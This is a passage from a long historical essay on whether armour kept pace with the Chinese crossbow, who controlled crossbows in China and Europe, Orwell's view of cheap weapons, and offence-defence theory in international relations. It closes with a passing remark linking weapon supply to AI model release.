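One surviving iron suit of the period has 328 plates. At that rate, the 587,299 plates would make about 1,790 suits. This figure is rough because suits varied. Finds from the Terracotta Army suggest 250 to 612 plates for a Qin suit, which would give between 960 and 2,350 suits. Fish-scale armour could need far more plates. Archaeology Magazine's *Fish-Scale Armor From Tomb of the Marquis of Haihun Analyzed* (2024) reports some 6,000 pieces from the tomb of Liu He, who was briefly emperor in 74 BC. If those came from two or three suits, the Donghai plates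 would make only 200 to 300 like them. Under any of these assumptions, the plates add very little to the armour in the other two entries.

English versions of the list contain other errors. Chinese Martial Studies gives 34,265 of the *jia* armours as imperial property, but this is the number of imperial crossbow bolts, probably copied onto the wrong line. World History Encyclopedia places the arsenal at Luoyang and gives its crossbow total as 11,181, which is only the imperial share.

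Excluding the plates, the arsenal had 206,025 suits of body armour and 537,707 crossbows, or about 2.6 crossbows per suit. It had 8.5 crossbows for each suit of *kai*, a word that usually meant metal armour. These ratios are not good evidence that the crossbow had beaten armour, because nobody knows how many soldiers the arsenal served.

 

Chinese Martial Studies suggests that helmets and shields, at about 100,000 each, are the best guide to the size of the force. If so, there were two suits of body armour for every helmet, and nearly everyone could have worn one. The crossbows would then include a large reserve, perhaps including weapons captured in the region's earlier rebellions. Officials are unlikely to have kept 200,000 suits of armour if they thought that bolts had made it useless.

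An inventory records what a government thought worth storing, not how often bolts went through armour, and this one doesn't give the crossbows' draw weights. Frontier records sometimes have more detail. Academia Sinica's *Monthly and Seasonal Records of Military Supplies from the Guangdi South Platoon* describes a register on 77 wooden slips that lists the number and condition of crossbows, arrows and other equipment at two beacon stations. *甲卒小考* (髙村 2021) transcribes a slip from about AD 6 to 12 that lists twelve "six-stone" crossbows and 1,200 bronze-headed bolts for a unit of 53 infantrymen.

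If the stone was the ordinary Han weight of about 30 kg, those crossbows had a draw weight of around 180 kg, compared with the 76 kg in the earlier calculation, which was the entry level for a Han crossbowman. With the same assumed draw length and efficiency, a six-stone crossbow would deliver 200 to 280 J, enough to pierce most of the 2 mm plates in the European table at close range. A bow this heavy may have been less efficient, but this estimate is the best reason to think that the technical half of Needham's claim was true of ordinary Han iron armour.

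Some of that armour was also badly made. Around AD 150, the writer Cui Shi complained that corrupt officials and dishonest craftsmen were producing brittle metal and suits too small to fit.

### Steel armour and armoured horses

Armour improved around the end of the Han and over the following centuries. In the early third century, the prince Cao Zhi offered to return several suits that the previous emperor had given him, including two kinds of "brilliant" armour. This was polished steel, which armourers made by removing excess carbon from iron. Chen Lin, a poet of the same period, praised armour of "the finest steel refined a hundred times". A report of 231 mentions the capture of 3,100 crossbows and 5,000 suits of "dark armour", which was probably also good steel.

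These texts show that steel armour existed and that its owners were proud of it. But the poem praises a breastplate's shine without describing how it held up when shot at, and the suits a prince received as gifts were probably better than what most soldiers wore.

The change in cavalry armour is easier to follow. The Donghai arsenal already had 5,330 sets of horse armour in 13 BC, though early sets may have protected only part of the horse. Around AD 200 the warlord Cao Cao boasted that he had faced an enemy with 300 sets of horse armour when he had only ten. By the early fourth century, sources mention the capture of thousands of armoured horses in a single battle. A tomb picture from 357 shows a rider and horse almost completely covered in armour.

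Horse armour reduced a serious weakness of cavalry. At Agincourt, archers who could not pierce a knight's breastplate could still wound his horse. A Chinese crossbowman facing cavalry in the fourth century was less likely to manage this. The crossbow also lost much of its popularity in these centuries, though possibly for other reasons.

### Arrows and bolts under the Tang

The most impressive stories about Chinese armour come from the wars at the start of the Tang dynasty (618–907). Li Daoxuan, a cousin of the future emperor Li Shimin, cut his way through an enemy army and back several times, until the arrows sticking out of his armour made him look like a porcupine. In another battle, arrows and spears had little effect on Li Shimin's heavy cavalry.

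Nothing in these stories indicates that the arrows came from crossbows. They show that good armour could protect a man from many arrows from ordinary bows, but a heavy crossbow bolt might have gone through.

Even against bows, it isn't clear that armour was gaining. Modern estimates put the effective range of a composite bow (made of wood, horn and sinew) against armoured men at about 60 m in the Han and 70 to 90 m in the Tang. These estimates may rest on different assumptions, so the increase may not be real, but they don't show the range shrinking.

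The Tang evidence on crossbows is mostly about their numbers. A model expeditionary army of 20,000 had 2,000 crossbowmen, or 10%, compared with 30 to 50% in some Han armies. Two Tang military writers wanted 20% of the infantry to carry crossbows, while another source recommends five bows for every crossbow. Tang writers gave the weapon an effective range of 225 m, which doesn't suggest they thought it weak.

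Chinese writers complained that the crossbow was slow, since a crossbowman could shoot only about three times before the enemy reached him. According to an eleventh-century writer, the Tang had so little confidence in the crossbow that they gave crossbowmen halberds as well. The men tended to throw down their crossbows and charge, and others had to follow and collect the crossbows (quoted in World History Encyclopedia, via the historian C. J. Peers). A manual of 759 describes a better solution, in which ranks of crossbowmen took turns shooting and loading to the beat of a drum.

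Tang armour was nonetheless substantial. About 60% of soldiers on active service had armour, and surviving iron plates are 2.2 to 2.8 mm thick, thicker than a typical fifteenth-century European breastplate. The plates also overlapped, which would have added protection. One can't say whether they would have stopped a bolt from a six-stone crossbow without knowing how good the iron was.

### Shen Kuo's two reports

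Evidence from the Song dynasty (960–1279) comes much closer to a test of whether armour caught up with the crossbow. In his *Dream Pool Essays* (about 1088), the scholar and official Shen Kuo describes armour made by the Qiang of Qingtang, a people on the north-western frontier. Their smiths hammered thick iron cold to a third of its original thickness, which would have hardened it. They left a small lump unhammered at the end of each plate, apparently to show how thick the metal had been.

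A Song garrison kept one of these suits in a box as a treasure, and the commander Han Qi tested it. A strong crossbow could not pierce it at fifty paces, about 75 m. One bolt did go through a plate, but only because it hit a lacing hole, and the edge of the hole curled back the bolt's iron point.

So by about the 1040s, some armour could stop a bolt from a strong crossbow at a moderate distance, but it was rare and the Song had not made it. Shen adds that Chinese armourers copied the lumps onto inferior plates, where they were only decoration.

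Shen was equally impressed by a new crossbow, the "divine-arm bow", which an officer presented to the Song court some time after 1068. The user put a foot in a stirrup to draw it. Shen writes that it shot 300 paces and could pierce layers of armour plates, though not necessarily at that distance. According to another account, a crossbow of 1068, probably the same weapon, pierced a tree at 140 paces.

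Other Song writers agreed with him about the crossbow. The official military manual of 1044 calls it "the strongest weapon of China", as quoted in World History Encyclopedia. Zeng Gongliang, one of the manual's compilers, thought it most useful for piercing hard objects, shooting at long range and defending mountain passes.

These views are compatible if strong crossbows could pierce ordinary armour but not the best armour, as was broadly the case in Europe in 1400. Writers in the Song dynasty had reason to praise their army's main advantage over the nomads, so the crossbow may have been somewhat less effective than they claimed. But they probably wouldn't have kept recommending it for piercing hard objects if most enemy armour stopped its bolts.

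### Why the crossbow declined

Zhong dates the crossbow's peak to the Han, and his reasons for its decline have little to do with armour. Han triggers were highly standardised and took little effort to release. Some had a sight with a marked scale, similar to the rear sight of a modern rifle. Triggers from the next few centuries vary widely in size and shape. By the eleventh century the scale had disappeared so completely that when a tomb robber found an old trigger with one, Shen Kuo had to work out that it was for aiming.

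Han-type bronze triggers disappeared after the Song. Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) crossbows instead had a small lever of wood, bamboo or bone, like the primitive crossbows from which scholars think the Chinese weapon developed.

Zhong's explanation is that military technology in China tended to reach a "satisfaction point", after which rulers saw no need to improve it. They mainly wanted to secure their farmland. Their enemies were nomads, who had worse weapons, and rebellious peasants, who had worse weapons still. Chao Cuo had similarly told his emperor that the Han was far ahead in weapons but needed horses and riders. Rulers also worried about losing control of any weapon they improved.

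This explanation fits some periods better than others. Triggers became less standardised between the third and sixth centuries. China was divided for most of that time and its rulers were fighting rivals with similar weapons, so they can't have felt very satisfied. The loss of large, centrally run workshops seems a more likely cause of the change.

Zhong's evidence is also mainly about triggers, but the force of a bolt depends mostly on the bow. A poor trigger makes a crossbow harder to shoot well, and a very weak one limits its draw weight. But the divine-arm bow suggests that crossbows could become more powerful even while their triggers stagnated.

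The main alternative explanation for the crossbow's decline is heavy cavalry. The dates fit fairly well, since armoured horsemen became common as the crossbow lost favour. A crossbowman with time for only three shots would also have found them hard to stop. However, Chao Cuo recommended crossbows against cavalry in 169 BC, with carriages to protect the shooters, and the manual of 1044 describes massed crossbows as the most effective weapon against nomad charges. Heavy cavalry probably made unprotected crossbowmen more vulnerable without making the weapon useless.

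Horses may also have affected how much Chinese armies relied on the crossbow. Tang commanders came to prefer lighter, more mobile cavalry, and horsemen can shoot a bow more quickly than a crossbow. The Tang later lost their north-western pastures, and Chinese cavalry almost disappeared as a serious force. The Song, who were short of horses, relied on infantry and valued the crossbow highly. The crossbow's popularity seems to have depended at least as much on the kind of army a state could raise as on the enemy's armour.

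The strongest evidence against armour as the main cause of the crossbow's decline is that armies replaced crossbows with bows. Crossbows pierced armour better, so if armour had made them obsolete, bows should have become obsolete first. Instead, the Tang chose more bows, and Ming arsenals were still making bows a thousand years later. Between 1619 and 1622 the arsenals produced 42,800 bows and 6,425 muskets, but the records mention no crossbows.

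### How long the advantage lasted

The crossbow's advantage over leather and wooden armour was clear by 169 BC and probably lasted as long as people wore such armour. Nobody can give a firm date for when its advantage over iron armour began or ended. The crossbow was a leading weapon for about 560 years, from the battle of Ma Ling in 341 BC to the fall of the Han, but armies may have valued it for its range and ease of aiming as well as its penetration.

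Armoured cavalry was common by the early fourth century AD, some 650 years after the battle of Ma Ling. Han Qi's test came nearly 1,400 years after the battle, and even then only exceptional armour passed. The adaptation lag was therefore not over, and armour may never have caught up with the strongest Chinese crossbows.

Needham's technical claim is therefore plausible for the Warring States and the Han if it means that a strong crossbow could pierce most armour at close range, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that armour made no difference. Changes in tactics and in the make-up of armies probably did most to reduce the crossbow's importance after the Han, with better armour helping mainly by protecting cavalry. Neglect explains the later loss of the bronze trigger better than it explains the first decline. By the seventeenth century the Ming were spending on guns instead.

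## Who could own and use the crossbow

A strong crossbow of the Warring States or the Han could probably pierce most armour at close range. Such crossbows could have limited what lords could do by force only if commoners had them and kept them after the fighting ended, because a conscript who had returned his crossbow to an arsenal could not use it to resist taxation.

### Why a cheap weapon might weaken a lord

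A lord who rules by force relies on a few well-equipped men being able to beat many badly equipped ones. Prices in Rogers (1993), *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, show how the crossbow could threaten that advantage. In the mid-thirteenth century, a knight's horses, arms and armour cost about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. In the early fifteenth century, a man could buy a crossbow, sword, helmet and padded jacket for as little as 15s 4d. The two prices are a century and a half apart, but they suggest a town could equip about 40 crossbowmen for the price of equipping one knight.

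Who could use a weapon depended on training as much as price. Knights had time to practise because other people worked their land, but peasants did not have that time. The Fitzwilliam Museum's *The Crossbow in Battle* says the crossbow lasted so long in Europe partly because it was easy to use.

Chinese armies seem to have thought that learning to use the crossbow well took longer. According to World History Encyclopedia, elite crossbow units under the Eastern Zhou (771–256 BC) trained for seven years. These men also marched long distances in armour, so much of their training was probably not in shooting, and a villager shooting from behind a wall could have managed with far less. He would still have needed strength, since the Han army expected a crossbowman to draw at least 76 kg.

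The easiest crossbow to use was the repeating crossbow, which one Chinese text recommends to scholars and palace women for self-defence. The text warns that the weapon has a very short range and shoots so weakly that the user has to poison the darts. Almost anyone could use this crossbow, but it would have been little help against a man in good armour.

It also matters whether people can make the weapon without their ruler's help. A village with suitable wood can replace a lost bow, but if a strong crossbow needs a precisely cast bronze trigger, the village depends on whoever runs the foundry to make one.

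### Common soldiers and the chariot aristocracy

The best support for Needham's political claim is the change in who fought. In the centuries before the Warring States, Chinese armies centred on an elite force in chariots, usually under the ruler or one of his relatives. Aristocrats were good archers because they had time to hunt. By the Warring States, large numbers of ordinary foot soldiers had crossbows, which reduced the value of a lifetime's practice with the bow. The aristocrats kept their bows and increasingly took to horseback.

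The crossbow probably sped up the move to mass infantry rather than starting it. *War and Peace*, a chapter on the early Chinese states, dates the start of that move to the end of the sixth century BC, about 150 years before the first recorded use of crossbows in battle. Archaeologists have found crossbow parts older than that battle, so the weapon may have contributed earlier than the written record suggests.

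The new armies gave commoners no more freedom from their rulers. The same chapter explains that states got ordinary people to fight by compelling them and cultivating a national identity, and that they governed conquered land through appointed officials instead of hereditary lords. A world history textbook from Macmillan adds that rulers surveyed land, taxed farmers and tried to weaken the lords' hold over their subjects. Rulers wanted those subjects as their own soldiers and weapon makers. Qin took this furthest, and became a much stronger state by conquering its rivals with mass infantry.

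A few soldiers benefited from the crossbow. In Wei, a man who met the standard for the elite crossbow troops won his whole family an exemption from taxes and labour service. Wei's rulers clearly valued such men, but few men qualified, and most peasants had no comparable service to offer.

Needham's claim fits this history better if the crossbow weakened the nobility by strengthening the central government, though that is nearly the opposite of commoners holding their rulers in check. In the essay that the Far East Reporter reprinted, Needham writes that he was sometimes tempted to explain China's unusual social structure by the disappearance of the feudal lords between ruler and people, early in the country's unification. If armies of crossbowmen helped kings do without those lords, the crossbow also helped create the officials who replaced them. This would connect the weapons of the Warring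 States with the unarmoured magistrate of the later empire.

Needham's picture of a government that relied on civil prestige is also incomplete. Sawyer (1999), in *Chinese Warfare*, rejects the traditional view that the Chinese outlook on war was essentially pacifist, and argues that for much of China's history the aim was to vanquish the enemy completely. Sawyer is writing about war, and an empire could be ruthless on its frontiers while scholar-officials collected taxes at home. But taxpayers presumably knew that the government had an army, so prestige may not have been the only reason they obeyed.

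### Crossbows in private hands

We know that some Han commoners owned crossbows because officials argued about taking them away. The *Book of Han*, the official history of the dynasty's first two centuries, reports that in the 120s BC the chancellor Gongsun Hong asked Emperor Wu to forbid the people to carry bows and crossbows. Gongsun complained that ten bandits with drawn crossbows could hold off a hundred officers. He reasoned that if the bandits had only short weapons, the side with more men would win, and that side would nearly always be the government.

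A courtier named Wuqiu Shouwang opposed the ban. He pointed out that Qin had destroyed weapons after conquering its rivals, and that people had then fought with hoes and sticks until the dynasty fell. The emperor put these objections to Gongsun, who gave way.

This is the closest thing in the Chinese evidence to Needham's political claim. Gongsun, a chief minister, believed that missile weapons let a small group resist a much larger number of the state's men, and he failed to get them banned. But he was worried about bandits, who could have endangered peasants as much as officials. He also wanted to ban ordinary bows, so he was probably more concerned about killing at a distance than about piercing armour. Wuqiu's reply implies that a popular revolt could bring down a dynasty without good weapons, which also fits the claim poorly.

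Later governments were stricter. The Tang Code, the criminal law of 653, let private individuals own bows, arrows, knives, shields and short spears but banned crossbows and armour. Owning one crossbow meant two and a half years of penal servitude, and owning five meant death by strangulation. Since ordinary bows stayed legal, the Tang must have thought the crossbow was especially dangerous. The penalty for one suit of armour was the same as for three crossbows, so they seem to have worried even more about armour.

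The Song government also tried to keep crossbows and armour out of private homes, with less success. Although it banned certain types of crossbow, shooting became popular for hunting and recreation, and young men from rich families formed shooting clubs. These clubs posed little threat to the social order, so officials may not have tried very hard to disarm them.

No government could have completely stopped people from making crossbows. Zhong notes that people in Yunnan and Guizhou, in the south-west, have continued to make them from wood and bamboo without metal triggers. Governments had more control over the best crossbows. Han workshops put the trigger in a bronze casing, which let it hold a more powerful bow than a trigger set directly into the wood could. A homemade crossbow was therefore probably weaker than an army one, although it is unclear by how much. The crossbows best at defeating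 armour would then have been the hardest for a peasant to get.

Officials also used crossbows against the people. In about AD 180 Yang Xuan, the governor of Lingling, faced a large rebellion with too few troops. He mounted repeating crossbows on wagons, linked them to the wheels so that they shot as the wagons moved, and blinded the rebels with windblown lime dust. His men tied burning rags to the horses' tails to drive the wagons into the enemy. The rebels shot back wildly and killed many of their own side. The rebels evidently had missile weapons too, but Yang had workshops, wagons and time to prepare.

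### The ban of 1139 and hired crossbowmen

The crossbow killed lords in medieval Europe. According to Matthew Strickland's *War and Chivalry*, quoted in a History Stack Exchange answer (2018), its victims in the eleventh and twelfth centuries included many knights and even royalty. The most famous is Richard I of England, who died of a bolt wound in 1199. Richard had used large numbers of crossbowmen himself, and his death did not obviously stop later English kings from ruling by force.

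In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops under the pope, prohibited the use against Christians of "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God". The ban also covered ordinary archers, so it is not good evidence of alarm at a new armour-piercing weapon, though popular histories often treat it as a sign that the powerful feared the crossbow. Strickland reads it as an extension of the Peace and Truce of God, the Church's effort to limit fighting among Christians.

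Strickland also says that commanders completely ignored the ban because the weapons were so effective. A Polish study of the Church's restrictions, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, similarly finds no major effect. The one ruler who may have complied is Conrad III of Germany. A 1961 magazine article says that he kept crossbows out of his armies for 13 years and tried to persuade other rulers to do the same, but that his soldiers were using them again by 1152. The article is weak evidence for events eight centuries earlier, though the story is believable. A ruler who gave up the crossbow would still have had to face enemies who used it, and the Church did not control the people who made and bought crossbows.

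Magna Carta, the agreement that English barons forced on King John in 1215, made him promise to send home his foreign crossbowmen and other foreign soldiers. It did not ban the crossbow, though another answer on the same site repeats the claim that it did. The barons' complaint was about armed men who answered only to the king, not about a threat from their own peasants.

Hiring foreigners gave a ruler the benefit of the crossbow without leaving thousands of trained crossbowmen among his subjects. The French king had Genoese crossbowmen at Crécy in 1346, where English longbowmen outshot them. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2021) describes a broader change in Italy, where city-states replaced citizen armies with hired foreign soldiers between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries. Machiavelli later called these mercenaries "useless and dangerous". A ruler risked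 betrayal whether he hired mercenaries or armed his own citizens.

### Did kings avoid the longbow out of fear?

In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (2015), the economists Allen and Leeson argue that fear of rebellion decided which missile weapon European rulers chose. They consider the longbow the better weapon, yet only England relied on it for more than a century, while France and Scotland kept the crossbow. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, but it was useful only if a ruler trained large numbers of people to shoot it, and those people could then fight for a noble who wanted the throne. Allen and Leeson argue that, of the three countries, only England was stable enough to take this risk.

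The best evidence for this comes from France. According to Rogers, Charles VI gave up an attempt to train the whole population with the bow when he realised that the archers together "would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles". This is almost exactly Needham's argument, except that the weapon is a longbow and the king avoided the danger by not training people to use it.

The claim that England was stable is harder to accept. When the security writer Bruce Schneier shared the paper's abstract in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016), a reader listed England's civil wars and revolts, including the rising of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the throne and the Wars of the Roses. Allen and Leeson could reply that France was less stable, and another reader quotes their description of its borders moving in and out between 1100 and 1450. But being safer than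 France isn't enough for their theory, which requires England to have been safe enough for its kings to arm commoners.

Training is a simpler explanation than distrust for why kings chose the crossbow. Rogers says the French tried many times to produce archers as good as England's and never succeeded, which suggests they wanted longbowmen but couldn't get them. England had built up its supply over decades of war with the Scots and Welsh. A crossbowman took much less time to train, so a king with little time to raise missile troops had a good reason to choose the crossbow even if he trusted his subjects.

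The price argument is also less clear than Allen and Leeson suggest. Rogers prices a well-equipped English bowman's outfit at £1 6s 8d, well above the 15s 4d for a crossbowman's. Most of the difference may be armour, since the bowman's outfit includes a brigandine (a jacket lined with small metal plates) and the crossbowman's only a padded jacket. But if a crossbowman's outfit could cost so little, the price of crossbows can't have done much to keep them from commoners.

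France did eventually arm commoners. In 1448 Charles VII ordered each parish to provide an archer, which created a militia called the francs-archers. Fear of armed commoners therefore did not permanently stop the crown from arming them, although Allen and Leeson could reply that the crown was more secure by 1448. *French Noble Archers from the lists of those appearing for royal musters* (2011) cites rules of 1481 that also required nobles with modest incomes, roughly 100 to 200 livres a year, to serve with the bow.

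Fear of rebellion probably influenced some rulers, as it did Charles VI, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Even in Allen and Leeson's theory, the rebels are nobles backed by commoners, so the weapon is dangerous only when somebody can organise the people who have it.

### The infantry revolution

Rogers makes the strongest case that weapons in the hands of commoners changed European politics. He describes an "infantry revolution" in which foot soldiers from the general population replaced aristocratic cavalry as the decisive force on the battlefield. Flemish, Scottish and Swiss infantry won early victories at Courtrai in 1302, Bannockburn in 1314 and Morgarten in 1315, but bad ground and the enemy's mistakes helped them. At Laupen in 1339, Swiss infantry beat a larger army with cavalry on an open field. At Crécy in 1346, English archers and dismounted men-at-arms defeated a French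 army about three times the size of theirs.

Rogers connects these victories with the growing political power of commoners. The House of Commons is first recorded as meeting separately from the Lords in 1341, after a series of victories in which English archers had proved their value. It began to demand concessions in return for taxes. In 1381 a poll tax set off a great revolt in England. The rebels mostly carried longbows, and their leader, Wat Tyler, had served in France. They got rid of the poll tax, though they did not get everything they wanted.

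Rogers accepts that governments listened to commoners partly because they needed money for long wars, which could explain much of Parliament's growth without the longbow. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that voting in parliamentary elections required an income of 40 shillings a year from land, the same income that obliged a man to own a bow. But Parliament introduced the voting requirement in 1430 to keep poorer men from voting, so it is poor evidence that their influence was growing.

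The crossbow played a small part in this. Crossbowmen had long fought beside men with pole-arms in the infantry "wall" that protected cavalry while it formed up to charge, but knights still dominated battles. That changed when infantry learned to stand against cavalry in close formation, with pikes and halberds or with massed longbows. In Flanders the craft guilds organised the infantry, and they gained political power after Courtrai. The crossbow, which could kill a knight, had by then been available to European commoners for two centuries without having this effect.

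Commoners also faced harsher treatment because they could kill knights. Knights had usually captured one another for ransom, but few commoners could pay a ransom, and common soldiers had little reason to spare a knight. The Flemings took no prisoners at Courtrai, and in 1328 the French killed some 6,000 Flemings at Cassel. The possibility of resistance may have made lords more careful about provoking commoners, but it also made them more brutal when they won.

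### Orwell and the supply of weapons

The English writer George Orwell stated the idea behind these cases as a general rule in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, but that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called longbows, muskets and rifles democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical ones. He expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power further, because only three or four countries had the industry to make it.

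Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule, and the Chinese crossbow is probably one of them. It was cheap enough for states to give to tens of thousands of common soldiers, yet it helped build an empire. Low cost favours whoever can buy in quantity, and in ancient China that was the government. Orwell thought even poor nations could get rifles, though these were fairly complex, because factories in scores of countries made them and smugglers could move them easily. A Han peasant had far fewer ways to get an army crossbow, which may help explain why the weapon's low cost favoured the state.

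Orwell also said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Rulers could answer the crossbow with measures other than armour. The Tang used criminal law, and European kings could hire crossbowmen of their own. Such measures are much harder to apply once people can copy the weapon themselves, which is one reason it matters whether AI developers let anyone download their models.

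The crossbow's political effect therefore depended on who controlled its supply as well as on what it could pierce. Gongsun Hong's complaint shows that crossbows in private hands could trouble even a strong government, so Needham's political claim has some basis. But in most of the evidence, rulers used the crossbow to build armies and, from the Tang onwards, tried to stop their subjects from owning it.

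## What offence-defence theory measures

The best Chinese crossbows mostly belonged to governments, so the weapon probably had its main effects on wars between armies. Political scientists study such effects using offence-defence theory, whose central claim is that war is more likely when conquest is easy. The theory became popular partly because the usual alternative explanation, the number of great powers, explains so little. Fearon (1995) suggests in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that this number changes too slowly to account for much of the rise and fall of war.

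### Why states that only want safety threaten each other

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the theory its usual form in 1978. He started from the security dilemma, in which a state that makes itself safer often makes its neighbours less safe. For example, a government may buy tanks only to defend its own land, but its neighbour can't be sure of that, so it buys tanks too.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much worse when attack has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and the answer mostly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. This matters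 in a crisis, when a government that expects to lose by waiting may attack even though it would have preferred peace.

He also asked whether anyone can tell attacking forces from defending ones. If they look different and defence has the advantage, a peaceful state can build forts without alarming anyone. If they look different but attack has the advantage, peaceful states may still need attacking forces, but they will get some warning when a neighbour starts buying them. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and all forces look alike, because a peaceful state then has to behave much as an aggressor would.

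The naval agreements of 1922 were meant to get out of this trap. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then defend its home waters but not go much further, and the Americans would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases to attack Japan.

George Quester's 1977 book on offence and defence made the simpler point that temptation leads states to attack more when they lose less by attacking and succeed more often. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, described ten effects, including temptation and fear. When conquest is easy, states want wider borders because their present ones are hard to hold. They hide their military plans, so rivals can misjudge them more easily. They negotiate less, since a small violation of an agreement could be fatal. They also buy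 more attacking forces, which makes conquest easier still.

States come to each other's aid faster when conquest is easy, because a neighbour's fall puts them in danger too. This counteracts the other effects of easy conquest, but Van Evera thinks they outweigh it.

Fearon raised a more basic objection, that easy conquest might make governments more careful because losing a war can mean losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned this way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also complicates the standard view, with a formal model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so a further shift towards attack does not always make them worse off.

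### A ratio of costs

None of this can be tested without a measure. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), proposed a ratio:

offence-defence balance = cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory ÷ cost of the defender's forces

A high ratio favours defence. At a ratio of 3, an attacker needs forces costing 300 to conquer a state whose forces cost 100. If a new weapon lowers the ratio to 1.5, the attacker needs only 150.

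Defence still has the advantage, since an attacker must outspend its victim by half. But two states with equal forces are now much less safe from each other. If one destroys a share *s* of the other's forces in a surprise attack and loses nothing itself, it can conquer the rest when *s* is at least 1 − 1/ratio. The surprise attack has to destroy two-thirds of the enemy's forces at a ratio of 3, but only a third at 1.5, which a government might think it could manage.

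A lower ratio also makes arms races larger if the same forces can attack and defend, and each state answers every increase with just enough to restore its margin of safety. At a ratio of 3, if one state adds forces costing 30, its rival adds 10, the first state adds 3.3, and so on, for a total of 45. At a ratio of 1.5, the additions are 30, 20, 13.3 and so on, for a total of 90.

| | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 1.5 |
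|---|---|---|
| Cost of conquering a state with forces costing 100 | 300 | 150 |
| How much stronger one state can be before it can conquer the other | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Share of an equal enemy's forces that a surprise attack must destroy | 67% | 33% |
| Total arms added after one state adds 30 | 45 | 90 |

When the ratio is below 1, each state must answer the other's increase with a larger one, and the race has no natural end. Either of two equal states could also conquer the other, so both would want to attack first. But Van Evera writes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. A claim that a technology "favours attack" may therefore mean either that the ratio has fallen or that it is below 1. The second claim needs much stronger evidence.

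### The crossbow in the field and on the wall

The crossbow could have moved this ratio in either direction. In a realistic example with invented figures, a state spends 100 to defend open country with armoured nobles in chariots, and an invader using the same kind of troops needs to spend 150. If the invader can succeed with cheap crossbowmen for 90, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the crossbow has helped the attacker.

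Suppose a walled city has a garrison that costs 100, and a besieger needs forces costing 300 to capture it. The garrison then replaces some of its spearmen with crossbowmen at no extra cost, and the besieger now needs forces costing 400. The ratio of the besieger's cost to the garrison's has risen from 3 to 4, even though crossbow bolts pierce the same armour as before.

The besieger can also have crossbows, so the ratio rises only if the garrison gains more from them. It probably does, because a man behind a parapet can load in safety while his targets stand in the open. The result in the field is less certain. An army with crossbows and time to prepare its ground, like Qi's at Ma Ling, might gain more than the army advancing on it.

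Gongsun Hong's complaint about bandits implies a rough ratio for a different kind of fight, with the government needing more than ten men for every bandit. By headcount, this is a very strong advantage for the defenders, who in this case were the bandits.

Van Evera uses ancient China as one of his three tests, and he thinks the balance there shifted towards attack. In his account, defenders generally had the advantage until about 550 BC, winning three great battles between Jin and its rivals in 632, 598 and 567 BC. Mass infantry, conscription and much larger armies then let invaders march past border forts, and better siege engines made the forts easier to take. The number of independent states fell from about 200 in the eighth century BC to seven by the late fifth century and one by 221 BC, and war became more frequent and much more brutal.

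He does not mention the crossbow, and the dates suggest that it wasn't the main cause. Most of the 200 states had disappeared before the first recorded use of crossbows in battle, in 341 BC. The crossbow may have helped Qin conquer the remaining states by making mass infantry more effective, but it also helped defend the cities that Qin had to capture.

The number of surviving states is also a doubtful measure. A large state can conquer a small one even when the ratio is high, and each conquest makes the winner richer and better able to afford the next. Van Evera himself calls the Chinese test weak, because historians know too little about the period to rule out other explanations for the rise in warfare.

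### What leaders believed in 1914

His evidence from Europe since 1789 is stronger, and the First World War is the most important case in it. By 1914 armies had accurate fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches, all of which helped defenders. Railways also helped defenders, who could bring up reserves by train, while invaders had to walk because gauges differed between some countries and retreating armies tore up the track.

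Most leaders nonetheless believed that attack had the advantage. Jervis traces the mistake to Bismarck's wars of 1864 to 1871. Prussia had won them quickly and with fairly small losses, and people assumed the next war would follow the same pattern. France adopted a highly offensive war plan in 1913, and Russia in 1914. Governments made alliances in advance because they expected to have no time to find allies later. In July 1914 Russia and France hurried to mobilise before Germany could gain a lead. Van Evera finds nine of his ten effects in these years, although conquest was very hard.

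Everyone understood that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in its harbour, so at the start of the war each navy prepared to defend itself. The same governments, in the same crisis, rushed to attack on land. Comparing land and sea is therefore about as close to an experiment as the case allows.

Keir Lieber, one of the theory's main critics, argues that German leaders in 1914 understood that the war could be long and bloody, and chose it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe. If so, their belief in attack explains less than Van Evera thinks. Jervis had noted that the German chancellor was among those who feared the consequences. But a government can expect a terrible war and still think it will do better by striking first. Lieber's evidence therefore weakens the claim that leaders choose war because they expect an easy victory more than it weakens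 the claim that they attack early to gain an advantage.

Van Evera finds that, since 1789, war has correlated loosely with the real offence-defence balance and closely with the perceived one. But he made the estimates himself and calls some of the data sketchy. Anyone coding the beliefs people held in 1914 also knows that war broke out that August, which makes it easy to find what the theory predicts.

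Leaders can also overestimate the strength of defence, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s. They were slow to unite against Germany, whose commanders were working out how to use tanks for rapid breakthroughs.

### Disputes about the theory

Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and found that scholars were using "offence-defence balance" to mean several incompatible things. Some meant the ease of taking territory. Others meant the characteristics of weapons, such as mobility, or the resources needed to overcome a defence, or the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical work, though some of its components might be useful separately.

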